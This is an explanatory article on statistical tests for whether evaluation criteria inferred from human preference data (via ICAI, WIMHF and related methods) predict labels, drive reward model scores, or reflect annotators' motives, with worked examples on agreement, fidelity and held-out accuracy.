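# Testing whether evaluation criteria inferred from preference data are real

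## What recovered criteria are and what is claimed for them

A recovered criterion is a property of text, described in plain words, that a method has inferred from a record of people's choices. Examples are "gives a direct answer" and "uses numbered lists". Researchers want such criteria because developers train chatbots on so many human choices that nobody can read them all and say what a chatbot would learn from them. A method can reduce these choices to a page of short phrases that researchers can read, but they need several different tests to determine whether the phrases are true and what they are true of.

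### Preference pairs and reward models

Recovered criteria are inferred from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response was preferred. The label usually comes from an annotator, a person who reads both responses and picks one. Sometimes a large language model (LLM) picks instead, and it is then called an LLM judge. Datasets differ considerably in who chose and in what setting. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions, has 648 pairs with labels from four annotators each. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from members of the public who type in their own questions. For PRISM, 1,396 people from varied backgrounds talked to 21 different models, often about values and contested topics.

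Preference data normally record which response was chosen but not why, and *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap. Any two responses differ in many ways, so the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she liked the small classes and the liberal arts focus, and wouldn't consider that she chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet, but her choice fits both explanations.

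A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs that reads a prompt with one response and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a probability between 0 and 1. When t is response A's score minus response B's, the result is the predicted probability that A is preferred. This is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A leads by one point, and 0.88 if A leads by two. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 when the winner leads by a point and 1.31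 when it trails by a point. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged.

Developers then use the reward model to train a chatbot. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the reward model has picked up the equivalent of the alphabet explanation, the chatbot will learn that too. The Bradley-Terry formula does little to prevent this. A language model represents a text along hundreds or thousands of numerical dimensions, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that when Bradley-Terry is applied to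 so many dimensions, it treats every difference between two responses as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

### How two methods recover criteria

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) reverses an earlier technique, Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") by hand and an AI system gives feedback according to it. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from the choices in preference data and look for a list of at most n principles with which an LLM would reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

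An LLM first sees one pair at a time with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, each worded as an instruction such as "select the more polite output". By default, it does this under two different prompts for each pair, which produces many near-duplicates. To reduce them, the method converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the embeddings into clusters and keeps one principle at random from each. Next, an LLM goes back over the pairs and applies each remaining principle, voting for the first response, the second response, or "not relevant". The method compares these votes with the labels and discards principles that do not help or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and returns the top n.

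A list like that is not a complete decision rule. One principle may favour brevity and another detail, so they may point to different responses in a pair. Clifford and colleagues stress that the list does not settle such conflicts, so the LLM applying it has to settle them by some unwritten logic. Any figure for how well a constitution reproduces the labels therefore measures the list and the LLM together.

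*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces WIMHF, a method that works in the opposite order, starting with the differences between responses and using the labels last.

It converts both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. On these differences it trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a short code in which most entries are zero. Here the code has 32 entries, of which about four are active for a typical pair. With so few to spend, each entry tends to settle on one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis, and its sign shows which of the two responses has more of it. In the second step an LLM reads five pairs with large values on an entry and writes a short description of what sets the responses apart. The method checks each description against fresh pairs and drops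 the ones that fail. The third step is a regression, which brings in the labels:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × entry + γ × difference in word count)

The number of interest is β, which measures how strongly the described property goes with winning once length has been taken into account. (α is a constant, and γ does for length what β does for the property.)

This order of work lets WIMHF, unlike ICAI, distinguish measurable properties from expressed ones. Movva and colleagues call a property measurable if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and expressed if it also predicts the label. If both responses to every prompt take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, no amount of labelling can show which view the annotators favour. A criterion may therefore be missing because annotators did not care about it or because the dataset never gave them the choice.

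The two methods also tend to fail at different steps. An ICAI principle starts as an LLM's guess at the reason for a choice it has already seen. Because an LLM can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, the principle's credibility depends almost entirely on the testing step. A WIMHF criterion starts as a real difference between texts, so the risk is more that the short phrase used to name it may describe the underlying number badly. Both methods ultimately link a criterion to the choices through a statistical association with the labels. In another approach, Wojtowicz and colleagues have an LLM write reasons for choosing each side of a pair, then condense them into a handful of named dimensions.

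### Three claims in one sentence

Calling a criterion on such a list real could mean at least three things. The first is that it summarises the labels in the preference data, so that when two responses differ on it, the one with more of it wins more often (or less often) than chance. The second is that it drives a reward model's scores, so that raising it in a response while keeping everything else the same would change the score. The third is that it influenced the annotators' choices.

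Both groups make only the first claim. Findeis and colleagues say that their principles correlate with the annotations, but that they cannot show any annotator used those principles. Their software displays a warning to that effect whenever it produces a constitution. Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that their features may not causally affect human preference. Both groups add that a model trained on the data can learn a pattern whether or not anyone intended it. The second claim may therefore be true, but neither method establishes it.

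The vocabulary is looser than the disclaimers. WIMHF defines an "expressed preference" as a feature that predicts the label, but its running text describes what annotators "prefer" and "disprefer". A reader who takes those verbs literally moves from the first claim to the third without new evidence.

The criterion "longer responses win" can summarize preference labels very well even if length did not influence the annotators. In an invented dataset of 100 pairs, one response in each pair is longer. In 80 pairs it is longer because it answers more of the question, and in the other 20 it is only padded. The annotators care only about completeness, so they choose the longer response in the 80 pairs and choose at random in the 20. The longer response therefore wins about 90 times out of 100.

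The invented numbers exaggerate a familiar pattern. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models may come to favour length because longer responses in the training data tend to be more comprehensive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give completeness and conciseness as an example of properties that seldom occur together, which leaves few pairs in which their effects can be separated.

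A reward model trained on the same 100 pairs could learn to score responses by length or by completeness. If it scores by length, it gets about 90 pairs right. If it scores by completeness, it gets the 80 right and has to guess on the 20, which also comes to about 90. The training penalty differs, however. A model that scores by completeness can be nearly certain on the 80 pairs and give even odds on the 20, for a total penalty of about 14. A model that scores by length alone can't separate the 20 from the rest, so its penalty is about 33 at best. But a model can reach the lower penalty only if it can distinguish a fuller answer from a padded one. Length is easier to learn, so a model that misses this distinction may score by length instead. If it does, the second claim is true and the third is still false. If it scores by completeness, only the first claim is true. Developers can also deliberately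 make the scores depend less on length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model built this way, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) lists earlier methods that penalise length during training or separate it from quality inside the reward model. With such a model, "longer wins" could describe the labels accurately but the scores poorly.

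The second claim can hold without the first. Even if a dataset is balanced so that the longer response wins exactly half the time, a reward model trained partly on it may still score long responses higher, because reward models often learn from several datasets and start out as language models that may already have biases. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, for instance, all learned from a collection that merges several preference datasets. A criterion recovered from one dataset need not describe a reward model trained on several.

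The third claim can hold alone. Suppose annotators prefer long answers, but the two responses in every pair were matched for length. The labels then contain no evidence of that preference, so a reward model trained on them cannot learn it. Disagreement can also hide a motive. If half the annotators want more detail and half want less, length influences all of them, but their preferences cancel out when the labels are averaged.

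A claim about what people prefer may also be wrong in general but right for certain people or prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Because the same people write the questions and judge the answers, a preference for jargon in the pooled labels may mostly reflect the experts' taste. Length is sometimes a real criterion too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) refers to "length-sensitive prompts", on which annotators do favour the longer response.

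How much of this needs to be established depends on how the criteria will be used. The first claim is enough to justify inspecting the pairs behind a worrying criterion. A developer needs to establish the second before blaming a reward model for a chatbot's habits. The third carries the most risk, particularly when the list describes a demographic group. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit the same data, and that a malicious reader could pick the one that supports a discriminatory statement.

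### Which test bears on which claim

The easiest test is to set some pairs aside, recover the criteria from the rest, and check whether they predict the labels on the pairs set aside, which are called held-out comparisons. This bears on the first claim. It cannot test the third, because length would pass in the invented dataset above, with about 90% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. Predicting a reward model's scores instead of human labels does not test the second claim either. It shows that the criterion summarises the scores, but such a summary can be as misleading about what drives the scores as a summary of labels can be about what moved people.

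In some datasets, annotators explain in their own words why they preferred a response. If these stated reasons match the recovered criteria, that supports the third claim, though how strongly is debatable. People are not very good at reporting why they chose something, a point for which Movva and colleagues cite a 1977 psychology paper by Nisbett and Wilson, and a brief comment may omit much of what mattered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar still recommend asking for reasons, because one can learn so little from the labels alone about what each person wanted. Stated reasons do not bear directly on the second claim, because a reward model trained only on the choices does not use them.

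Testing the second claim requires an intervention. A counterfactual edit is a rewrite meant to change one criterion of a response and nothing else, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The reward model scores both versions, and the average gap over many edits estimates the criterion's effect on the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues use edits because they argue that correlations can mix the effects of several features. Padding makes the answer longer without making it more complete, a comparison that was missing from the 80 informative pairs. The result holds for the model that did the scoring, and another model trained on the same labels could behave differently.

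The most direct test of the third claim is to have people judge the same edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this separately from the model scoring, collecting three human judgements on each of 100 edited pairs per property and taking the majority vote. However, the people who judge the edits are seldom the people who made the original labels, a problem that better editing cannot solve. A positive result for length, for example, shows that people of this sort respond to length when asked in this way, and one has to assume that the original annotators did too. The problem is much smaller if an LLM judge supplied the labels, because a researcher with access to the same version of the model can give it the edited pairs with the original instructions.

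## Checking that a written criterion can be applied

Every later test requires a person or an LLM to apply the written criterion. To find out whether "more empathetic" responses win, for example, a reader has to mark the more empathetic response in each pair. If two careful readers mark different responses, a result based on one reader's marks reflects that reader's idea of empathy rather than the written criterion.

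Poor marking can also hide a real preference. Suppose annotators choose the more empathetic response in 80% of pairs, but the reader correctly identifies that response in only 59% of them, and the errors are unrelated to which response the annotators chose. The reader's pick will then match the annotators' choice in only about 55% of pairs (0.59 × 0.80 + 0.41 × 0.20). A researcher might drop the criterion as unimportant when the only problem was its wording.

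### Fidelity: does the phrase match the feature?

A WIMHF criterion consists of a number that the autoencoder computes for each pair (the feature) and a phrase that an LLM wrote to describe it. Fidelity measures how closely the two match. The LLM writes five candidate phrases per feature, each after reading a different sample of pairs with values in the feature's top 5%. For each candidate, a second LLM reads 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is not zero. It marks a pair +1 if the phrase applies more to response A, −1 if it applies more to response B, and 0 if it applies to neither. Movva and colleagues then compute the Pearson correlation between marks and feature values, and keep the phrase with the highest one:

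r = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here zᵢ is the feature's value on pair i, mᵢ is the mark, and z̄ and m̄ are their averages over the 300 pairs. The numerator is large when high values go with +1 and low values with −1, and the denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1. Even a perfect reader would usually score below 1, because the marks take only three values while the feature varies continuously. If the feature's values followed a bell curve centered on zero, a reader who picked the right response every time would score about 0.80.

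Even a meaningless phrase will have some correlation with the feature by chance. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero, and researchers often accept a result if the p-value is below 0.05. But WIMHF has 32 features to test. If all 32 phrases were meaningless, 1.6 of them would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The chance of any false pass is then at most 32 × 0.0016, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The same problem arises when researchers test many candidate criteria against the labels.

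A phrase can pass this test and still be a poor description. With 300 pairs, it needs a correlation of only about 0.18, which means that the marks account for 3% of the variation in the feature (0.18 squared). When the feature and the marks are both either +1 or −1, each equally often, the correlation is the share of pairs marked correctly minus the share marked wrongly. A correlation of 0.18 then means 59% correct, the accuracy of the reader described above who nearly lost the preference for empathy. Using more pairs lowers the threshold further, to about 0.06 with 3,000. The test also corrects for the 32 features but not for the five phrases tried for each. Correcting for all 160 phrases would raise the threshold for 300 pairs from 0.18 to about 0.21. Researchers should therefore report the correlation as well as whether the phrase passed.

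Across seven datasets, 160 of 224 features passed. The lowest count was 16 of 32, for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the highest was 31 of 32, for Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues note that fidelity depends on the interpretability of the feature, the quality of the phrase and the reliability of the reader. A failed feature may therefore capture a real difference that the LLM described badly.

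The test can also miss a phrase that is too broad, because it uses only pairs on which the feature is active. For example, if a feature responds only to emojis at the end of a message, the phrase "uses emojis" would do well on the test but would also apply to many pairs on which the feature is zero. This matters when researchers apply the phrase to ordinary pairs, as Movva and colleagues do when they compare preferences across datasets using 10,000 random pairs from each. Including some zero-valued pairs in the test would reveal the problem.

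### Do independent readers agree?

Fidelity cannot be computed for an ICAI principle because the principle has no underlying number. For both methods, researchers can still check whether independent readers apply the wording in the same way. Asking people whether a criterion seems clear is a weaker check. Movva and colleagues asked three outside researchers whether 47 of their features were interpretable, and at least two said yes for each feature. The researchers judged whether they could easily apply each phrase but did not apply it to any responses, so their answers don't show whether they would apply it in the same way.

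The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the readers agree less than expected by chance. In the invented example below, two readers each decide whether 100 responses meet a criterion.

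| Criterion | Both yes | Only reader 1 | Only reader 2 | Both no | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a numbered list | 45 | 5 | 4 | 46 | 91% | 50% | 0.82 |
| Gives a veiled threat | 1 | 5 | 4 | 90 | 91% | 90% | 0.13 |

For numbered lists, reader 1 says yes 50% of the time and reader 2 says yes 49% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.49 for two yeses plus 0.50 × 0.51 for two noes, or 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.91, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.82. For veiled threats, the readers agree just as often, but almost entirely because both say no. Of the ten responses in which either reader saw a threat, both saw one in a single response.

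In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of items, but their kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every item fell into one class. A sample with so few positive cases hardly tests whether readers can apply a criterion, so a kappa this low does not prove that they cannot. It is better to choose a sample in which the criterion appears about half the time and to publish the counts.

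Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, argue that picking the friendlier of two responses is often easier than giving each a consistent friendliness score. Shuffling the two responses in each pair also fixes chance agreement at 50%. However, their version of kappa leaves out pairs marked "both" or "neither", so it cannot measure disagreement about whether a trait applies at all.

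*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024) includes an agreement test in its method for finding criteria. The method looks for "vibes", ways two models' outputs differ, such as in how formal or friendly they are. A vibe must be well defined, which the paper takes to mean that several evaluators agree on which output ranks higher on it. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, compare each pair of outputs twice, with the order swapped the second time. If a judge's answer depends on the order, it counts as a tie. The method discards any vibe on which the judges' agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.2.

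That threshold is lenient. With two equally common marks, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% agreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum kappa and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. In that study, three LLMs given identical instructions had an average kappa of 0.118.

Agreement between judges varied widely across the vibes that VibeCheck kept. On Chatbot Arena, kappa was 0.64 for bold and italics and 0.62 for humour, but 0.32 for personal pronouns, even though pronouns can be counted. The judges may have differed over how small a difference to treat as a tie. A short program could count the pronouns and apply a fixed rule for ties.

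LLMs can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In an example from Dunlap and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher mark for technical accuracy to a response with the wrong answer about a parabola. A second LLM that made the same mistake would have agreed. People therefore need to mark a sample too, preferably with at least two people marking each item so that researchers know how closely people agree with each other.

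When the criteria are fairly concrete, LLM judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marking exam answers against specific requirements had a kappa of 0.82, while an LLM judge had 0.69 with one of them and 0.64 with the other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tested whether responses broke particular rules, the figures were 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the LLM. Agreement is lower on vaguer criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges matched the human majority 78–84% of the time on "Addresses Requirements", but only 50–66% on "Clear Execution".

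There is no standard correction for the LLMs' errors. The judge in *BLUEX v2* tended to accept answers that people rejected, while the judges in the co-scientist study were stricter than the experts. A good kappa on one set of responses also doesn't guarantee a good kappa on another. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges had a kappa of 0.65 when marking the weakest of three research systems and 0.40 when marking the strongest.

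Most of these studies marked responses one at a time. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4o judge did something closer to the task here, deciding which of two responses better expressed a given value. It was right 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. But the researchers had chosen the responses to differ on that value, so ordinary pairs are probably harder to judge.

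### Do the responses differ on the criterion?

Readers may agree perfectly about a criterion that almost never distinguishes the two responses in a pair. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the criterion. In a dataset of 8,000 pairs, a criterion with 2% prevalence leaves 160 usable pairs. With that many pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. At 20% prevalence, the margin is about 2.5 points.

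WIMHF's prevalence figures record how often a feature is nonzero. The autoencoder allows only about four of its 32 features to be active on a typical pair, so average prevalence must be about 12.5%, however much the responses differ. Consistent with this limit, the 31 features kept for Community Alignment average about 12%. To estimate how often responses actually differ on a criterion, researchers have to apply its written description to a random sample of pairs.

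*Feedback Forensics* uses a similar quantity called relevance, the share of pairs in which the reader picks one response over the other. Findeis and colleagues multiply it by the kappa between a trait's marks and the human choices, and call the product strength. On Chatbot Arena, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity. A common trait with a weak link to the choices can have the same strength as a rare trait with a strong link. For example, a strength of 0.16 could come from a relevance of 0.8 and a kappa of 0.2, or from a relevance of 0.2 and a kappa of 0.8, so evaluations should report both numbers.

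A preference for a criterion can't be measured when the criterion has zero prevalence. In WIMHF's regression, for example, if the two responses to every prompt were equally accurate, the accuracy feature would be zero in every pair. Its coefficient β would always be multiplied by zero, so every value of β would fit the data equally well.

A feature may pass the fidelity test and still not predict people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, only 7 of the 22 features that passed also predicted the votes, compared with 29 of 31 on Community Alignment. Part of that gap may come from sample size, since Community Alignment is the largest dataset in the study, which makes weaker associations easier to detect.

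The way a dataset's responses were generated largely determines which preferences it can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four responses together that reflected diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses were fairly constant in style and differed more often in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues or recommended luxury options.

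Zhang and colleagues measured how often independently sampled responses leave out particular values. On everyday prompts, four responses sampled independently from one model included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. For "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, the figure was 30%. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. People's preferences on both dimensions nevertheless varied widely in the researchers' survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Standard training methods also did poorly at teaching models these preferences from PRISM's responses. The absence of "respects tradition" from a list of criteria recovered from PRISM is therefore weak evidence that its annotators did not care about tradition. Developers can look for such gaps before paying anyone to annotate,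 because checking which preferences a set of responses can measure does not require labels.

### Repairing a criterion

Some criteria fail because they combine several ideas. One of WIMHF's phrases for Community Alignment is "omits social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes". If one response discusses the environment and the other discusses AI, the reader has no basis for choosing. Splitting the phrase into three criteria fixes this and shows which theme matters. Having the LLM mark each criterion separately also helps. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), separating the criteria appeared to matter more than adding examples for one of the two LLMs tested.

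The direction of the scale must also be clear. VibeCheck defines both ends of each scale, for instance "low = formal, high = friendly". WIMHF describes whatever response A has more of, which can produce negative phrases such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions". Readers may have trouble with the double negative when a response doesn't fit that description. Rewording it as "emphasizes tech solutions" and reversing the sign of the feature keeps the same information. A clearly negative kappa is a sign that one reader has the scale backwards.

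Examples can settle borderline cases, but they don't always help. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that including brief examples in each criterion raised agreement between LLMs and people by 3–4% on yes-or-no marks, while having an LLM expand the criteria lowered it by 15–20%. In the rubric-modification study, examples and context always improved agreement on essay scoring, but on instruction following they helped Llama and not GPT-4o.

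Repairing a criterion can also make LLMs agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges score news summaries. They then had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the parts of the scoring instructions on which the judges disagreed most. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two readers, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Researchers who repair a criterion should therefore compare the LLMs' new marks with people's marks on pairs that were not used in the rewriting. For a WIMHF criterion, they should also measure fidelity again, because a phrase that is easier to apply may no longer describe the same feature.

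## Predicting held-out comparisons

Once readers can apply the criteria consistently, researchers can test how well the list predicts held-out comparisons. A good score is evidence for the list only if the test pairs are new and the score is higher than simpler predictors could achieve without the list.

### Splitting the data

Researchers should split the data before generating any criteria, ideally into three parts. The first is for proposing criteria, the second for selecting and weighting them, and the third only for the final scoring.

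Selecting the best of many principles can produce a high score even when none of them predicts preferences. Suppose a method tests 400 principles on 65 pairs, and each principle is no better than a coin flip. A single principle will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of the 400 will score about 68% if their errors are independent, but only about 50% on new pairs. These sizes are realistic, since Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidates in one ICAI experiment and used 65 training pairs in another.

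Findeis and colleagues also recovered lists for two Chatbot Arena users who had labelled only 12 and 9 pairs, and scored each list on the same pairs that had produced it. They accept this because they wanted to explain those particular choices. The first user's list raised an LLM judge's accuracy from 83% to 93%, which is about one extra pair out of 12. But this score can't show whether the list captures the user's taste or merely fits those 12 decisions.

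When several pairs share a prompt, all pairs from one conversation should go in either the training data or the test data, not both. PRISM's annotators, for example, rate up to four responses at a time, so one prompt can yield several pairs that contain the same response. If a random split divides these pairs between the two sets, a criterion that describes one popular response will look like a general preference. Clifford and colleagues add a copy of each pair with the two responses swapped, to cancel any effect of position. A researcher who does this should split the data first, so that each pair stays in the same set as its copy.

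Whether to hold out annotators as well as comparisons depends on whom the list of criteria is meant to describe. New pairs from the same annotators are a fair test if the list is meant to describe only them. If it is meant to describe people more widely, the test labels should come from annotators whose choices the method has not seen. Otherwise the list can score well by capturing the habits of a few prolific annotators.

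Before scoring, researchers should freeze the criteria's wording, number and weights, as well as the LLM and its instructions. Someone who sees the test score, rewords a weak criterion and scores again has started training on the test data. Clifford and colleagues avoid this in ICAI+, their refinement of ICAI. They have an LLM rewrite mediocre principles after seeing pairs on which those principles succeeded and failed, and they take all of these pairs from the training data.

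### Turning a list into predictions

The simplest approach is to show an LLM judge the list and the two responses and ask it to pick a response. In ICAI's AlpacaEval experiments, the prompt told the judge to follow the rules where they applied and to choose at random where they did not. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt still relies on the LLM's knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the list. For individual users, they wrote a stricter version that forbids the judge to follow its own opinion.

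The alternative is to mark each criterion separately and combine the marks with a regression. If x₁ is the mark for the first criterion (+1, −1 or 0, as in the fidelity test), x₂ the mark for the second, and so on, the regression is:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

The training labels determine the weights w, which anyone can inspect. Combining the marks with a regression also doesn't introduce LLM bias, although the LLM that made the marks may have biased them.

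Movva and colleagues test WIMHF by running a regression on the autoencoder's feature values instead of on marks, so their score evaluates the features and not the phrases that describe them. To test the phrases, a researcher would have an LLM or a person mark the held-out pairs using only the phrases, then run the regression on those marks.

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the prediction matches the label. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. The two measures can differ a lot for the same predictor. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues' reward model has an AUC of 0.769 but an accuracy of 68.6%, so comparing one method's AUC with another's accuracy would unfairly favour the first method.

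Researchers can also calculate accuracy for a single criterion, counting only the pairs to which it applies. They need to report this accuracy with the share of pairs counted, which Clifford and colleagues call coverage. The table uses figures from Findeis and colleagues. Its last column, coverage × (accuracy − 50%), shows how many percentage points above chance someone would score by following the criterion where it applies and flipping a coin elsewhere.

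| Select the response that… | Dataset | Coverage | Accuracy | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list format | AlpacaEval | 12.2% | 73.4% | 2.9 |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | Chatbot Arena | 97.1% | 57.1% | 6.9 |
| presents ambiguous or non-committal language | AlpacaEval | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1 |

The principle about lists is much more accurate than the one about length, but the length principle improves the overall prediction more than twice as much. The perfect score in the last row comes from a single pair. On Chatbot Arena, where the same principle applied to about 66 pairs, it was 30.4% accurate.

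### What to compare a score with

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5, and always choosing response A does no better if the responses are in random order.

Length is a more demanding baseline, and measuring it doesn't require an LLM. The table shows that even an LLM's rough judgement of which response is too long predicts about 57% of Chatbot Arena's labels. A list that scored 57% on the same pairs would predict no better than that judgement alone. Movva and colleagues control for length when they estimate the effect of each feature, but their AUC comparison doesn't include a model that uses only length. Some of their features, such as the use of headings and lists, probably go with longer responses, so word count might account for part of their score.

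A black-box reward model can use anything in the text, so its accuracy gives some idea of how predictable the labels are, provided it has enough training data. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned PairRM, a reward model with 400 million parameters, on a version of AlpacaEval in which they had reversed every label. After training on 65 pairs, it got 38.5% of the test pairs right, which is worse than guessing, because so few examples could not undo what it had already learned. With 324 pairs it reached 50%. A list of criteria that beats this model could still be far from the best possible score.

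Disagreement between annotators limits how often any predictor can match their labels. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, the highest possible accuracy is between 70% and about 82%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. It can exceed 70% because a predictor can name the more popular response every time, while individual annotators sometimes choose the other one. The limit is highest when the same share p of annotators favours the more popular response in every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.70 when p is about 0.82, so a perfect predictor would match a single annotator's label about 82% of the time. The limit is lowest when annotators are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. They still agree 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and the best possible accuracy is also 70%.

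Majority votes are usually easier to predict than individual labels. But AlpacaEval's four annotators can split two against two, and Findeis and colleagues break these ties at random. No method can predict the resulting labels better than chance.

### How much WIMHF's features predict

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. They also ran a regression on the full embeddings that the autoencoder had learned the features from, which have 1,536 numbers per pair instead of 32. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so the results mostly concern matters of taste. The table gives the AUCs on five datasets. The Reddit pairs are comments labelled by their upvotes, and HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic.

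| Dataset | Features | Embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 65% or 67% |

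The last column subtracts 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, from each AUC before calculating the share. Using the means, the share is (0.672 − 0.5)/(0.766 − 0.5), or 65%. Movva and colleagues report 67%, which is the average of the five shares in the table. Their other headline figure, that the features achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain, also matches an average over datasets, whereas the means would give 85%. Both calculations are valid, but they hide the variation between datasets, since 67% is close to the share for Reddit but very far from the share for HH-RLHF.

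These are good results for a predictor that uses only about four active features per pair. On average, AUC drops by 0.063 from the reward model to the embeddings and by another 0.030 from the embeddings to the features, so most of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied. Because the features come from the embeddings and both predictors use the same kind of regression, adding more features would recover at most about a third of the gap.

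On HH-RLHF, the problem may be that a regression gives each feature one weight for all prompts. The dataset combines conversations in which annotators chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Findeis and colleagues found that lists recovered from one part did not appear to transfer to the other. If annotators reward refusals in one part and penalise them in the other, a single weight has to average the two. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can score refusals differently in the two parts. This explanation is unproven. When Movva and colleagues used embeddings that included the prompt, the AUC on HH-RLHF stayed about the same, at 0.645.

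Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with ICAI, using ten criteria from each method on each of five datasets. In regressions that controlled for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 criteria had a statistically significant association with the labels, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. When both methods' criteria were in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, because overlapping criteria explain some of the same variation in the labels. WIMHF seems to find more distinct associations, but the counts don't show how well either list predicts the labels.

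### The LLM judge's own preferences

An LLM judge can score well with a worthless list of principles, because its developers have already trained it to prefer the kinds of response people prefer. ICAI's AlpacaEval experiments show how much this can inflate a list's score. Findeis and colleagues inferred principles from 65 pairs, tested them on 65 others, and repeated the process with six random seeds. They did this with the original labels and again with every label reversed, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. GPT-4o generated and applied the lists.

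| Labels | Test pairs | GPT-4o without a list | GPT-4o with the list | GPT-4o without a list, answers inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
| Reversed | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversed | 324 | 33.8% | 61.5% | – |

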